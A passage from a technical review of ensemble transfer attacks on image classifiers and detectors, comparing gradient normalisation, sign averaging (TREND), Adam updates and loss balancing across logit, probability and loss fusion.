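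*TREND* provides the most direct evidence that unequal gradients can weaken an attack, a problem it calls "gradient domination". For one CIFAR-10 image and three versions of ResNet-18, the sign of the averaged gradient was almost identical to the sign of one model's gradient. *TREND* instead takes the sign of each model's gradient, averages the signs and takes the sign of the result. This was up to 1.56 times as successful as averaging the gradients and needed no more computation.

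The advantage was greatest for small perturbations. The other attacks did almost as well at a limit of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), which is half the usual limit in transfer experiments. *TREND* measured success on the ensemble itself, which predicted by majority vote, so the result doesn't show that the images would transfer better to a held-out model.

Averaging the signs of the gradients discards more information than dividing each gradient by its norm, because it removes differences in magnitude between pixels as well as between surrogates. With two equally weighted surrogates, wherever the gradients have opposite signs, the signs average to zero and the pixel value does not change on that step. If the gradients are perpendicular, this may happen to about half of the pixel values. Dividing by the norm moves such a pixel value in the direction given by the surrogate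 whose normalized gradient is larger there.

The main risk of either method is giving an uninformative surrogate as much weight as the others. Its gradient may be tiny because its outputs barely depend on the image or because rounding has removed most of the signal, and normalisation then amplifies what is left. If the gradient is exactly zero, the attacker must skip that surrogate or add a small constant to the denominator.

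In a targeted attack, loss fusion gives a larger signal to surrogates that are not yet fooled, and normalisation also removes this advantage. Normalisation may therefore help most early in an untargeted attack, when loss fusion gives little weight to confident surrogates, and least late in a targeted attack.

Normalising the surrogates' gradients does not make them point in the same direction. If 20 gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, their sum has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with each of them.

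Separate Adam updates, as in the targeted experiments of Liu and colleagues, also reduce differences in gradient size, but they scale each pixel's update using a running average of that pixel's past squared gradients. If a surrogate's gradient shrinks during the attack, its updates shrink too, because the average still includes the earlier, larger gradients. With the common decay setting of 0.999, the weight of an old squared gradient takes about 690 steps to halve. Adam may therefore reduce a surrogate's share of the combined update once the image has fooled it, which is useful in a targeted attack.

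Adam uses little memory, since it stores two image-sized arrays per surrogate, but it can also turn a negligible gradient at one pixel into a full-sized change.

### Balancing the losses

Loss balancing, which Cai, Tan and Asif used for object detectors, relies on the size of each loss instead of the size of its gradient. Surrogate $k$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} L_j}{K\,L_k}$$

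where $L_k$ is the surrogate's loss before the attack starts. The attacker needs only the loss values, so balancing adds almost no computation. Weights that adapt during the attack, as in the method of Chen, Yin and colleagues, in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, are a further way to change the shares.

Balancing helped more than a larger perturbation. With balancing, the average success rate on the held-out detectors was 28% at a perturbation limit of 10, while without it the rate was only 19% even at a limit of 30. Balancing at a limit of 30 raised the rate to 48%. At a limit of 10, the unbalanced attack reached 24% when it used five queries to adjust its weights, slightly less than balancing achieved without queries. Balancing had a smaller effect on segmentation models, whose losses were already similar in size.

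Cai, Tan and Asif say that attacks on classifiers usually involve similar loss values because all the models use cross-entropy. This is roughly true of a targeted attack in the running example, where the losses are 6.0 and 2.4 with C as the target label. But in an untargeted attack, the losses start at 0.021 and 0.408, a ratio of about 1 to 20.

Balancing corrects this at first. When a surrogate is nearly certain of the true class, $-\log p$ is close to $1 - p$, so dividing by the loss almost cancels the effect of saturation. Surrogate 1's signal rises from about one-sixteenth the size of surrogate 2's to 1.2 times its size.

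But if the attacker keeps those weights, surrogate 1 dominates once both surrogates give A a probability of 0.05 or less, because their residuals are then almost equal and the weights give surrogate 1 about 20 times the signal. Recomputing the weights at every step would avoid this. If A had a probability of 0.05 in surrogate 1 and 0.01 in surrogate 2, the ratio would be 1.5 to 1.

Recomputing the weights would be harmful in a targeted attack, where a small loss means that the surrogate already gives the chosen label. In the earlier targeted example, with logits of (0, 3, 0) and (8, 0, 0) and the second class as the chosen label, it would change the ratio of the signals from 1:11 to about 7.6:1, favouring the surrogate that the image already fools. Even fixed weights can favour the wrong surrogate. With C as the chosen label in the running example, they change the starting ratio from 1.1:1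 to 1:2.3, although surrogate 1 is further from giving that label. Success with detectors is therefore a poor predictor of success in targeted attacks on classifiers.

Balancing is limited because a loss's value does not determine its gradient. Adding 100 to one surrogate's loss would leave its gradient unchanged, but balancing would give that surrogate a much smaller weight.

### What remains after normalisation

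If the attacker normalises every surrogate's gradient and then applies the same weights $w_k$, probability fusion and loss fusion take identical steps, apart from rounding. For each surrogate, their residuals differ only by the positive factor $\rho_k / w_k$, which dividing by the norm removes. The two methods are also equivalent under *TREND*'s average of signs. Probability fusion must therefore lose any advantage it has over loss fusion, such as the lead of nearly 3 points in Dong and colleagues' tests with momentum.

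After normalisation, logit fusion still differs from the other two methods because its residual points along $q - e_y$ for every surrogate. The methods then differ only in how they distribute the residual among the wrong classes. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so all three methods coincide.

In the running example, the remaining difference is small at the first step. The cosine similarity between the residuals for logit fusion and loss fusion is 0.998 for surrogate 1 and 0.996 for surrogate 2. The difference could grow if the surrogates began to favour different wrong classes. If one gave nearly all its probability to B and the other to C, while the fused model split its probability equally between B and C, the similarity would be 0.87 for each surrogate. The Jacobians can make the difference at the pixels larger or smaller than the difference between the residuals.

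None of the three direct comparisons tests the fusion methods both with and without normalising each surrogate's gradient. Doing so would separate the effect of the surrogates' shares of the combined gradient from the effect of agreement on a wrong class. No other published experiment seems to do this, although one could easily be in an appendix. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' test of gradient alignment, in which logit fusion still did best. But alignment does not equalise the gradients' lengths, so the surrogates' shares could still explain that result. A full test would need only five attacks: ordinary logit, probability and loss fusion, normalised logit fusion, and one normalised attack that represents both probability and loss fusion.
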